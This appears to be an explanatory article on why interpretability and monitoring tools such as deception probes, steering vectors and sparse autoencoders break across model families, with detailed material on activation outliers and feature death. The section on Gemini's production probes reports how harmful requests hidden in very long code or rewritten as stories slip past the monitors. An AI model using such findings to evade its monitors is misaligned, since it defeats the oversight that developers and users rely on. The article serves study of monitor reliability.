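# Why interpretability and monitoring tools break across model architectures

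## What white-box tools read, and what it means for one to fail

A large language model predicts the next piece of text by passing long lists of numbers through a stack of layers. White-box tools work on these numbers. Some read them to detect when a model is deceiving its user or when a user wants help with a cyberattack, and others change them to alter what the model writes. A black-box method needs only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box tools appeal to people who work on AI safety because a model's text can mislead, and the numbers may contain information that the text leaves out.

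A tool that works on one family of models often works worse on another, and sometimes fails entirely. Researchers disagree about why. To understand the disagreement, we need to know what the tools read and what has gone wrong when one fails.

### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. Every layer then computes something from that vector and adds the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. In symbols:

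h_next = h + F(norm(h))

Here h is the vector for one token at one layer, F is the layer's computation, and norm is a rescaling step. After thirty layers, h is the original token vector plus everything those layers added. Layers pass information to each other only through the residual stream, so it is the natural place to look for what the model has computed so far. Each number in h is an activation, and h as a whole is an activation vector. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

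The rescaling step, normalization, strongly affects what a layer receives. Many models use the version from *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019), which divides each entry by the root mean square of all the entries and then multiplies it by a learned constant for that coordinate. Suppose the constants are all 1 and the input is (1, −1, 5). The squares are 1, 1 and 25, their mean is 9, and the root of that is 3, so the layer receives (0.33, −0.33, 1.67). Multiplying the input by ten doesn't change this result, because the divisor also grows tenfold. But if only the 5 changes, to 100, the divisor rises to about 57.7 and the layer receives (0.017, −0.017, 1.73). The first two entries reach the layer about nineteen times smaller than before, although their values in the residual stream are unchanged.

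This step applies only to the layer's own copy of the running sum, h. The sum itself keeps its original length, so a tool that reads h directly is exposed to differences in scale that are removed from the next layer's input.

### Four tools

A linear probe turns an activation vector into a single number. It consists of a list of weights w, as long as h, and its score is

score = w · h

that is, each entry of h times its weight, all added up. If the score passes a chosen threshold, the probe raises an alarm. To find w, a researcher runs labelled texts through the model, stores the activation vectors and fits a classifier to them. For deception the labels can come from instructions: *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) pairs an honest instruction with a deceptive one and uses a dataset of true facts as the model's response.

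The best w depends on the average of each group of vectors and on the covariance within the groups, which measures how widely each coordinate varies and how far each pair of coordinates rises and falls together. Suppose honest and deceptive texts differ by 1 on average on each of two coordinates, but the first coordinate has a variance of 100, for reasons unrelated to honesty, and the second has a variance of 1. A good probe then gives the first coordinate a hundredth of the weight it gives the second. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) gives the general rule, which is to multiply the difference between the group averages by the inverse of the covariance within the groups. This covariance depends on the model, so the same labelled texts yield different probes on different models.

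A steering vector changes the model instead of reading it. The usual recipe takes the average activation vector over texts that show some property, subtracts the average over texts that lack it, and adds the difference to the residual stream while the model runs:

s = mean(h with the property) − mean(h without it), then h → h + a·s

The number a sets the strength of the push. A steering vector and a probe are poor substitutes for each other, even when they come from the same texts. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions on three models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and the direction that best detected truthfulness or positive sentiment was never the one that best steered toward it. The recipe for a steering vector also assumes that the examples point in roughly the same direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measured this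 agreement for many behaviours by taking the angle between each example's difference vector and the average of all of them. Where the examples agreed, steering had a larger effect and pushed fewer cases in the wrong direction.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, serves a more exploratory purpose. Neural networks appear to hold more concepts than they have coordinates, and to store them as overlapping directions. An SAE is a small network that tries to pull them apart. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a common type, which encodes the vector, keeps a few entries and decodes:

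z = keep the k largest positive entries of (W_enc(h − b) + b_enc), then ĥ = W_dec z + b

The list z is much longer than h, with perhaps 8,192 entries, of which only 64 may be active at once. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b until ĥ comes close to h. Each entry of z is a feature, which ideally stands for one concept that a person can name.

The lens is the simplest of the four. At the last layer, a model multiplies the normalized residual stream by a fixed matrix W_U, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*, to do the same thing early:

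lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h)), with h from a middle layer

On OpenAI's GPT-2 this turns 1,600 activations into scores for 50,257 tokens, and the results make sense. Partway through the network, after the words "GPT-3, an", the top guesses were "enormous" and "massive". This logit lens needs no training at all. It does need the middle layers to use the same coordinates as the last one, and nothing in the design of a transformer guarantees that. (The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for changes of coordinates between layers.)

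### AUROC and thresholds

Most studies evaluate a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen deceptive text a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change the AUROC, but it puts a threshold chosen beforehand in the wrong place. A probe can therefore have the same AUROC on two models and still need a threshold chosen separately for each.

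A probe with a high AUROC can also miss most of the cases that matter. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do errands in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, and labelled the runs in which an agent's report misled the user. They then replayed transcripts from Gemini agents through an open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied a probe for outright false claims to its activations. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but with the threshold set so that 1% of neutral turns raised a false alarm, it caught only 7 of the 37 deceptive runs. It caught 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. With so few cases, the exact counts would shift with another sample. Still, a monitor that checks millions of conversations has to keep its false-alarm rate at the low end of that range, where AUROC is least informative.

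### Copied tools and repeated recipes

The complaint that a tool "does not transfer" can refer to two quite different events.

One kind of failure occurs when a team copies a trained probe from one model to another. A probe trained on GPT-2 has 1,600 weights, but an activation vector in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries. The program halts because it can't multiply vectors of different lengths.

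A probe copied between models of equal width would still fail, and the failure would be harder to notice because the probe would still return a number. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, by rotating every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. They set normalization aside, but a rotation doesn't change the root mean square, so the argument still holds once the learned constants are moved into the neighbouring weights. Suppose a model has two coordinates and represents deception on the first. After a ninety-degree rotation, deception is on the second, and a copied probe with weights (1, 0) measures something unrelated to deception. There is no reason to expect two models trained from different random weights to settle on the same coordinates, which is why Sadeghi and Becker fit a map between two models before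 transferring any direction.

Closely related models are an exception. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) trained a lens on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by training LLaMA further. On general web text, the copied lens was at most 0.3 bits per byte worse than a lens trained on Vicuna itself. On assistant conversations, they found no significant difference between the two. The further training evidently left LLaMA's internal coordinates unchanged, or nearly so.

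The team can instead repeat the recipe, using the same labelled texts and procedure to build a new tool from the second model's own activations. Differences in width and coordinates are then no longer an obstacle, but the resulting tool may still work badly.

The logit lens is a clear example because its method is simple enough to leave little room for error. It worked reasonably well on GPT-2. Belrose and colleagues report that on GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model of similar design, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of 32. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, it often returned the token the model had just read in more than half of the layers. Someone who knew only GPT-2 might trust that output and conclude that these models form their predictions only in late layers.

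Belrose and colleagues added a learned correction at each layer, so that the lens reads A·h + b instead of h, and trained it to match the model's final output. The corrected lens produced sensible predictions from the middle layers of models on which the plain lens had struggled. Those layers had contained the information all along, but in a form the plain lens could not read. A tool's failure is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks what the tool is meant to detect, and an auditor who treats a null result as an all-clear is making a mistake.

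In a starker example, Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with identical settings on several models and counted the dead features, which never become active on any input. Almost no features were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures.

We can blame a tool's failure on the new model only if the tool was built the same way for both models in every respect that affects performance, which is hard to ensure. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* varied four choices in the training of deception probes for Gemma-2-9B. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, the layer for 2.7%, and the dataset and the choice of tokens for even less. On Llama-3.3-70B, the wording accounted for 71.0%. Two teams that worded their instructions differently could easily mistake the effect of the wording for a difference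 between their models.

Keeping a setting the same across models can also be a mistake. When examples are scarce, the covariance rule needs a stabilizing constant, which Sadeghi and Becker call λ. Its effect depends on its size relative to the average variance per coordinate, which is about 0.01 in their Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in their Gemma model. A team that used a λ of 1 in both would get no error message, but the constant would outweigh the variance in Llama, leaving little more than the plain difference of averages, and have almost no effect in Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker therefore express λ as a multiple of each model's own variance.

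### Probes on Google's Gemini

These problems also matter outside the laboratory. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) notes that safety monitoring is a common use of probes in production. The best-documented case is Google's. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and say that their findings informed the probes now running in versions of Gemini that the public uses. Probes are attractive mainly because the model computes its activations anyway, so reading them adds almost no cost, while having a second language model read every conversation could double the cost. Their best probes performed about as well as language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

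They report that the probes had difficulty when the kind of input changed. They trained the probes mostly on short prompts and tested them on other kinds. In one test, they hid the harmful request in very long stretches of code, and the matching harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In another, a language model rewrote each attack as a story. The table gives the share of attacks that three of the probes missed.

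| Probe | Short prompts | Very long prompts | Multi-turn conversations | Attacks rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 47.56% |
| Attention (learned weighting of tokens) | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 43.39% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, highest window counts | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 42.46% |

The collapse in the second column happens because the linear probe averages its score over every token, so a request of 500 tokens among 900,000 contributes less than a thousandth of the total. Using only the highest-scoring short window avoids this dilution. Training on long prompts also cut an attention probe's miss rate to 1.34%, but took 22 times the training resources. Neither method helped much against the rewritten attacks.

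All of this happened with the model held fixed. A tool can fail because the texts have changed, even if it fits the model's coordinates perfectly. If a study changes the model and the test data together, researchers cannot tell which change caused the failure.

The paper matters in practice, but it offers limited evidence about differences between architectures. Its main tests use Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its supplementary tests use Gemma 2 9B, which is also a Google model. On Gemma, the ranking of the probes changed, and plain attention probes did about as well as any other on datasets where training and test texts came from the same source. Kramár and colleagues' own linear probe reached a median AUROC of 0.814 on Gemma, compared with 0.944 for a logistic regression (also a linear method) from earlier work on the same model. They attribute the gap to training settings they had tuned for larger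 probes, so a recipe that suits one probe may not suit another. These experiments don't show whether the window-based probe would keep its advantage on a Llama or Qwen model.

### Three views of the failures

The geometric view is that recipes fail because some models' activations have extreme values, uneven directions and erratic vector lengths, which disrupt the calculations the tools rely on. The training view is that models differ in what they have learned and how they compute it, so a recipe could fail even on activations without these problems. The shared-structure view is that separately trained models arrange concepts similarly enough for a fairly simple map to transfer a finished tool from one to another. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) presents the strong form of this view, that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation.

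## Outliers and uneven directions found by compression research

Researchers found the extreme values at the centre of the geometric view while trying to reduce the memory that large models need. *SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-3's 175 billion weights take at least 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each, or five 80-gigabyte graphics cards. Quantization stores numbers with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory and nearly doubles the speed of matrix multiplication, but the speedup requires quantizing the activations as well as the weights. The weights were easy to quantize, but the activations of large models were difficult.

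Someone who trains a probe can easily overlook a huge value in one coordinate, because the classifier can give that coordinate a tiny weight. Rounding has no comparable way to reduce the value's effect.

### How one large value erases the others

The most common method of 8-bit quantization turns every number into a whole number between −127 and 127:

step = (largest absolute value) / 127, stored value = round(x / step)

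Suppose a vector contains 0.8, −1.1, 1.3 and 1,000. The step is 1,000 / 127, or about 7.9. Dividing the three small values by 7.9 gives 0.10, −0.14 and 0.17, which all round to 0. Without the 1,000, the step would have been about 0.01, and rounding would barely have changed the small values.

In the models that Xiao and colleagues examined, the outliers were about 100 times larger than most other values, which left ordinary coordinates with two or three of the 256 available levels. On OPT-66B, an open model from Meta, average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 69.5% to 33.1% when a whole matrix shared one step size. Using a separate step size for each token didn't help (32.9%), because the same coordinates were large in every token. Using a separate step size for each coordinate restored accuracy to 69.4%, but the fast multiplication routines on graphics cards don't support this.

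In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found that rounding did more damage in larger models. Simple 8-bit rounding raised the perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of a model with 13 billion parameters from 12.45 to 19.08, making it worse than a rounded model half its size. They then kept 16-bit precision for any coordinate that reached a magnitude of 6 and multiplied the remaining 99.9% of values in 8 bits, which returned perplexity to 12.45. Models of up to 13 billion parameters had no more than seven such coordinates.

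Xiao and colleagues instead move part of the difficulty into the weights. They divide each activation coordinate j by a factor s_j and multiply the matching row of the weight matrix by the same factor, which leaves the product unchanged:

s_j = max|X_j|^α / max|W_j|^(1−α), usually with α = 0.5

If a coordinate's activations reach 100 and its weights reach 1, then s_j is 10, and both reach 10 after scaling. A coordinate whose activations reach only 1, with similar weights, keeps its scale, so the gap between the two coordinates' activations shrinks from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10. *DFRot* (2024) points out that scaling moves outliers from the activations to the weights without removing them, and that very large outliers make it hard to balance the two.

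Rotating the activations works better. *QuaRot* (2024) multiplies activation vectors by a Hadamard matrix, a rotation whose entries all have the same size, and adjusts the weights to match. If a vector has 4,096 entries, with one equal to 1,000 and the rest near 1 in size with mixed signs, the rotation spreads the 1,000 across all the coordinates, adding 15.6 or −15.6 to each (1,000 divided by the square root of 4,096). The step between adjacent 8-bit values then drops from about 8 to less than 0.2. With this method, LLaMA2-70B kept 99% of its performance on downstream tasks at 4 bits. The method works because rotating the residual stream doesn't change the model's output if the weights are adjusted to match, which is also why a copied probe is useless.

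Rotation solves the rounding problem, but it preserves the lengths of vectors and the angles between them. A tool that works poorly because lengths are erratic or directions are crowded will therefore work just as poorly after the rotation.

### Outlier features, massive activations and constant offsets

Researchers use the word "outlier" for at least three different things, and a remedy for one can miss the others.

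Dettmers and colleagues count a coordinate as an outlier feature if it reaches a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of layers and on at least 6% of tokens. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, they found about 150,000 outlier values in one text of 2,048 tokens, all in the same six coordinates. The share of layers affected jumped from 65% to 100% between 6 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. When they plotted the same data against perplexity instead of parameter count, the rise was smooth, so a model's size may matter less than how well it predicts text.

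A massive activation is a single number, at one coordinate on one token. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) count a value as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median of the layer's output. The largest value was 2,622 against a median of 0.2 in LLaMA2-7B, and 7,100 against 0.3 in Mixtral-8x7B. Such values are extremely rare, with at most four of roughly 40,000 activations qualifying when LLaMA2-7B read a short sentence. They also hardly depend on the input. Across 100 texts, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. It also stayed nearly constant from layer 2 to layer 30. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B, the affected token's whole activation vector also keeps its length and direction across inputs.

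A constant-offset dimension is a coordinate whose average is large compared with its variation, whatever its absolute size. A coordinate that stays between 0.49 and 0.51 has a strong offset, though it is far too small to be an outlier feature. One that swings between −8 and 8 can be an outlier feature, but its average is near zero, so it isn't a constant-offset dimension. In practice, many coordinates are both outlier features and constant-offset dimensions. Xiao and colleagues found that the outlier coordinates in OPT-13B were large on every token and varied little, and Dettmers and colleagues found that almost all outliers kept the same sign.

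A massive activation has the opposite effect on a coordinate's statistics. Suppose a coordinate is 2,622 on one token of a 4,096-token text and close to zero everywhere else. Its average is only 0.64, but its standard deviation is about 41. Subtracting the average from every vector therefore removes an offset completely and leaves the spike practically untouched. (Outlier severity, or gamma, which Simon and colleagues use to explain dead SAE features, is a measure of offsets.)

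Sun and colleagues tested whether massive activations are the same as outlier features. They applied the LLM.int8() criterion to LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, and added the condition that a coordinate must meet it in more than 90 of 100 texts. They found 10 outlier features in the smaller model and 25 in the larger, none of which carried massive activations.

That result is clean, but it covers only two models from one family. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes massive activations in Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 that appear in every token's vector. A value that is huge on every token would also count as an outlier feature, and perhaps as a constant offset, so either these phenomena are not distinct in those models or the paper uses the term more broadly than Sun and colleagues do. There is contrary evidence, at least for Qwen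 2.5. In *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025) found the two largest values of Qwen2.5-7B, about 9,057 and 5,757 in magnitude, on the first token.

Outliers also differ depending on where in a layer they are measured. Raman and colleagues recorded LLaMA-7B's activations just before and just after normalization. In the residual stream, before normalization, they found isolated spikes that often reached the thousands. In the normalized copy passed to the attention step, the spikes were smaller, and whole coordinates with large values also stood out. Two probes on the same layer can therefore pick up different outliers if one reads the residual stream and the other reads the normalized copy.

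### Which tokens carry the spikes

Sun and colleagues sorted models into three groups by the tokens on which massive activations appear:

- **The first token only:** LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2.
- **The first token and the first full stop or line break:** LLaMA2-7B and its chat version.
- **The first token, punctuation marks and some words with little meaning, such as "and", "from" and "of":** LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2.

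The three sizes of LLaMA2 fall into three different groups, so an auditor can't infer where the spikes are from the model family. Leaving out the first token when collecting activations removes every spike in LLaMA2-13B. In Mixtral, it leaves the spikes on punctuation and on "and" and "of", and those spikes then enter the averages and covariances used to build probes and steering vectors.

The coordinates where spikes appear are more predictable than the tokens that carry them. In LLaMA2-7B, the spikes always appear in coordinates 1415 and 2533. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) independently reports the same coordinates and finds that over 95% of the affected tokens receive unusually strong attention from other tokens. This link matters for the dispute over whether models need these values.

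Small changes in set-up can move the spikes. Many tokenizers can add a special marker to the start of a text. When Sun and colleagues switched this marker on, the spikes in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B stayed in the same places, but some of Mixtral's moved to the marker. Training Mixtral to follow instructions removed the spikes from its line breaks, while the spikes in the other chat models they tested were largely unchanged. So two teams studying the same model with different settings could be working with noticeably different data.

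### Anisotropy

Activation vectors are anisotropic when they crowd into a few directions and do not spread evenly. Kawin Ethayarajh drew attention to this in 2019, in a study of GPT-2 and of BERT, an early transformer from Google that fills in missing words. Ethayarajh's measure is the average cosine similarity of random pairs of tokens:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where |u| is the length of u. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If vectors spread evenly, random pairs average close to 0. In the last layer of GPT-2, almost any two words had nearly the same direction, which suggested that the vectors filled only a narrow cone.

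In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) showed that a few coordinates produce this effect. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, u_i v_i / (|u| |v|), so they could calculate each coordinate's contribution. In two late layers of XLNet, the average similarity was 0.887 and 0.981, and a single coordinate supplied at least 99% of each average. Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word one fixed vector, had averages of 0.130 and 0.104, and no coordinate dominated.

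A single large coordinate can dominate cosine similarity. If two vectors each have 767 entries set randomly to 1 or −1, their cosine is close to 0. Adding a 768th entry of 100 to both raises the cosine to roughly 10,000 / (10,000 + 767), or 0.93, even though the other entries are unrelated. Real values can be even more lopsided. In XLNet's final layer, coordinate 667 averages 180, while the others average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

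Timkey and van Schijndel call these coordinates rogue dimensions. They have large averages, vary more than the other coordinates, and largely determine which pairs of tokens look similar. When the researchers removed three coordinates from GPT-2's final layer, similarities computed from the remaining 765 explained only 23% of the variation in the original similarities. In layer 11 of BERT, the figure was under 5% after they removed just one coordinate. The narrow cone was therefore mostly due to a few coordinates rather than a property of the whole space. Standardization, a simple correction that subtracts each coordinate's average and divides by its standard deviation, made the similarities agree better with human judgments of word meaning.

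Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, reached a similar conclusion through pruning, a form of compression that sets weights to zero. They traced BERT-base's outliers to coordinates 308 and 381. In the BERT-family models, up to 95% of tokens had abnormally large values at outlier coordinates, and removing the outliers left the vectors fairly evenly spread. A footnote reports that two published versions of BERT-base, one from Google and one from the company Hugging Face, have outliers in different coordinates and with opposite signs, despite sharing the same design. A list of coordinates to ignore may therefore not work even for another training run of the same model design.

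### Counting directions

Another way to measure unevenness is to count how many principal components it takes to account for most of the variance. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variance, and so on. If the vectors spread evenly, it takes hundreds or thousands of components.

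Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, found that the number of components needed to explain the variance differs sharply between models. In the middle layer of GPT-2 (at three sizes), Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, a single component explains at least 90% of the variance. In Llama-3.1-8B, it takes 240 components to explain 50% and 2,051 to explain 90%. The corresponding counts are 310 and 2,279 for OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and 8 and 794 for Gemma-2-2B, which lies in between.

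This count and the average cosine are sensitive to different kinds of outlier. Principal component analysis subtracts the average first, so a constant offset has no effect on it, but a few spikes can dominate the result. Suppose one vector in a hundred has a spike of 8,000 at the same coordinate, and the other 1,535 coordinates of Qwen2.5-1.5B have a variance of about 1 each. The spike's coordinate then accounts for more than 99% of the total variance, even if the other ninety-nine vectors are spread perfectly evenly.

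Something like this probably explains part of the divide. Li and Subramani note that the collapse to one component coincides with extreme values. The maximum is about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in their Llama model. However, they collected activations only at nouns, verbs and adjectives, and Raman and colleagues found a value of about 300 on the first token of Llama-3.1-8B. The sample evidently included the spikes in Qwen and missed them in Llama. One likely reason is that Llama's tokenizer puts a special marker before the text by default, and the spike occurs on that marker. Qwen2.5's tokenizer adds no such marker by default, so the spike can occur on the first word of a sentence. The component counts are therefore a good guide to what tool-builders will find if they collect data this way, but weaker evidence about how ordinary tokens are arranged.

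A probe can still work in layers whose variance has collapsed to one component. Li and Subramani trained linear probes to detect English inflection, such as plural or past tense, and accuracy stayed near 0.9 or above at nearly all depths, including the collapsed layers. The evidence on steering is less clear. In their abstract, they report weaker steering in models whose middle layers collapse, but the one exception they single out in the steering experiments is DeBERTa-v3-Large, whose variance does not collapse in this way.

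### Measurements by family

Most of these findings come from models released before 2025. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) ran 24 newer models on the same 5,000 texts. Twenty of them had at least one massive activation by Sun and colleagues' test. The models' largest activations ranged from 122 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 696,320 in Gemma-3-27B.

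The older cutoffs work poorly for some of these models. Qwen2.5-1.5B has a peak activation of 7,968 but doesn't meet the criterion for massive activations, because the median in the same vector is 13.9 and the peak-to-median ratio is below 1,000. The vector containing Gemma-3-27B's peak has a median of 31, so the LLM.int8() cutoff of 6 would mark more than half of its coordinates as large. Using a fixed threshold here is as risky as using the fixed λ in probe training.

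Within a family, larger models usually have higher peaks, but differences between generations can outweigh this trend. At around 30 billion parameters, the peak rises from 30,848 in Qwen2.5 to 35,328 in Qwen3, then drops to about 1,850 in Qwen3.5. In Google's models, it rises from 157,696 in Gemma-2-27B to 696,320 in Gemma-3-27B. The Gemma 3 model had been trained to follow instructions and the Gemma 2 model had not, but this probably doesn't explain the increase, because instruction training changed the peak by a factor of at most 1.4 in three sizes of Qwen2.5.

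A model's design may also affect how large its outliers get. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the model's sub-networks. Chen and colleagues compared two such models with ordinary models of similar size from the same families, and the mixture-of-experts models had peaks 14 and 23 times lower. They don't claim that the design caused the difference, because they had only two pairs and the models in each pair may have been trained differently. Training alone can have a large effect. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose developers changed the rule for updating its weights. It was trained on a trillion tokens without developing the usual outliers.

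In the table, the peaks for LLaMA2 and Mixtral come from Sun and colleagues, those for GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 from Raman and colleagues, and the rest from Chen and colleagues. All the component counts come from Li and Subramani. The medians are only roughly comparable, because Sun and colleagues took them over a layer's whole output and Chen and colleagues took them within the single vector that holds the peak. A dash means these studies give no figure.

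| Model | Largest activation | Median | Components for 90% of middle-layer variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 450 | – | 1 (small, large and XL) |
| Pythia-6.9B | – | – | 1 of 4,096 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 0.2 | – |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 0.4 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 300 | – | 2,051 of 4,096 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 0.3 | – |
| OLMo-2-7B | – | – | 2,279 of 4,096 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,992 | 50.5 | 794 of 2,304 |
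| Gemma-3-27B (instruction-tuned) | 696,320 | 31.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 | 13.9 | 1 of 1,536 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 12.4 | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B (2026) | 956 | 3.4 | – |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (2026, mixture of experts) | 132 | 0.7 | – |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 43,008 | 5.9 | – |

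## The case for geometry: why sparse autoencoders train well on one model and badly on another

Extreme activations matter to safety work only if they damage the tools. The clearest evidence that they can comes from sparse autoencoders, which Simon and colleagues trained with identical settings on models of language, images, proteins and DNA. Almost no features were dead on GPT-2, while 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, but these models differ in nearly everything, so the contrast can't establish a cause by itself. A comparison within ESM3, a protein model, is more informative, because over 80% of the features were dead in early layers and under 20% in later ones. These layers share the same training, so the cause has to be something that varies from layer to layer.

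Dead features limit what an auditor can find. If 70% of a 32,000-feature dictionary is dead, at most 9,600 concepts can have a feature of their own. The remaining features may then each have to combine several concepts, even though an SAE is meant to separate them.

### How a constant offset kills features

The common type of SAE, called TopK, keeps only the k highest positive scores. At the start of training its offsets are zero, so a feature's score is simply w · h, where w is a vector of random weights with length 1. It has two parts:

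w · h = w · mean + w · (h − mean)

Here mean is the average activation vector. The term w · mean is the same for every token, so only the other term depends on the text.

Suppose a model has 4,096 coordinates, one of which stays near 1,000 while the rest vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A feature with a weight of −0.01 on the large coordinate has a constant part of −10 and a varying part with a standard deviation of about 1. Its score would rise above zero only if the varying part were ten standard deviations above its mean, so the feature is dead before training begins. A feature with a weight of +0.01 has a constant part of +10 and a positive score on every token. Only features with almost no weight on the large coordinate turn on or off depending on the text.

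The large coordinate in this example is a constant-offset dimension. Simon and colleagues measure how badly such offsets dominate a layer with outlier severity:

γ = |mean| / |s|

where s is the vector of per-coordinate standard deviations. In the example, |mean| is 1,000 and |s| is about 64 (the square root of 4,096), so γ is about 15.6. GPT-2's middle layer has a γ below 1, and AlphaFold3's is about 15.

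### From gamma to a death rate

Because the weights are random, the constant parts of different features follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of |mean|/√d, where d is the number of coordinates. The varying part of a typical score has a standard deviation of |s|/√d. The ratio of the two standard deviations is γ. Since d cancels out, a given γ means the same thing in narrow and wide models.

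A feature survives if even one test token lifts it above zero. In 100,000 draws from a bell curve, the highest typically lies about 4.26 standard deviations above the average. A feature therefore dies if its constant part is more than 4.26 of the smaller standard deviations below zero, which gives

P(never positive) = Φ(−C/γ), with C ≈ 4.26

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

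A TopK SAE sets a higher bar, because a feature must also rank among the k highest of n. When γ is large, the constant parts decide the ranking, and almost the same k features come out on top for every token. Replacing zero with the score needed to join them gives

P(never in the top k) ≈ Φ(t_k − C/γ), with t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n)

For k = 64 and n = 8,192, t_k is 2.42. The right-hand column below includes the features in the middle column, because a feature whose score is never positive never reaches the top 64.

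| γ | Never positive | Never in the top 64 of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Φ(−0.85) = 20% | Φ(1.57) = 94% |
| 15 | Φ(−0.28) = 39% | Φ(2.14) = 98% |
| Without limit | 50% | 99.2% |

For AlphaFold3, the predicted 98% matches what Simon and colleagues measured before training.

The first test of the formulas used synthetic data with an adjustable γ. Death rates rose steadily with γ, and the curve for scores that are never positive fitted closely. The second test covered 454 combinations of model and layer. The rank correlation between γ and the share of dead features was 0.82 for features that are never positive and 0.89 for features that never make the top k. A value of 1 would mean that sorting the layers by γ also puts them in order of death rate. The formulas had no parameters fitted to the data, which makes the agreement more impressive.

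When the formulas are wrong, they predict too many never-positive features. Some ESM3 layers had 5% to 15% fewer than predicted, because rare tokens produced much larger scores than would be expected from a bell curve. In one such layer, a typical feature's highest score was 8 standard deviations above average. Tokens like these gave positive scores to features that the formula counted as dead.

The method of measuring γ also matters. Simon and colleagues normalize each activation vector before computing γ, because multiplying a vector by a constant doesn't change which features score highest on it. Without this step, the correlation between γ and death rate across the layers of DINOv3-7B, a vision model, turned negative (−0.61). An auditor who computes γ from raw activations could rank the layers in the wrong order.

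### Why longer training doesn't revive them

An SAE subtracts an adjustable offset b from every activation vector, so training could in principle remove the problem by moving b to the mean. A feature whose score is always negative can recover only this way, because it contributes nothing to the output and training therefore has no signal for adjusting its weights. When Simon and colleagues froze b on synthetic data, these features stayed dead permanently.

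But b moves slowly when the mean is large. The effect of a small change in a feature's weights is proportional to the size of the input, while the effect of a change in b is not. The live features therefore learn to reproduce the mean long before b does, and the remaining error is then too small to move b much further. At γ = 20, b reached 99% of the mean within about 120,000 steps when the features were frozen, but only 87% after a million steps of normal training. At a γ of 30 or more, b had covered 50% to 70% of the distance to the mean after 2 million steps, and 75% to 90% of features were still dead.

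The length of the mean vector matters separately from γ. AlphaFold3 and one layer of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15, and both began with about 98% of features dead. AlphaFold3's mean vector was 160 times longer. After the same amount of training, the share was still 98% there but had fallen to 83% in ESM3. (AlphaFold3's 72% comes from a separate set of runs.)

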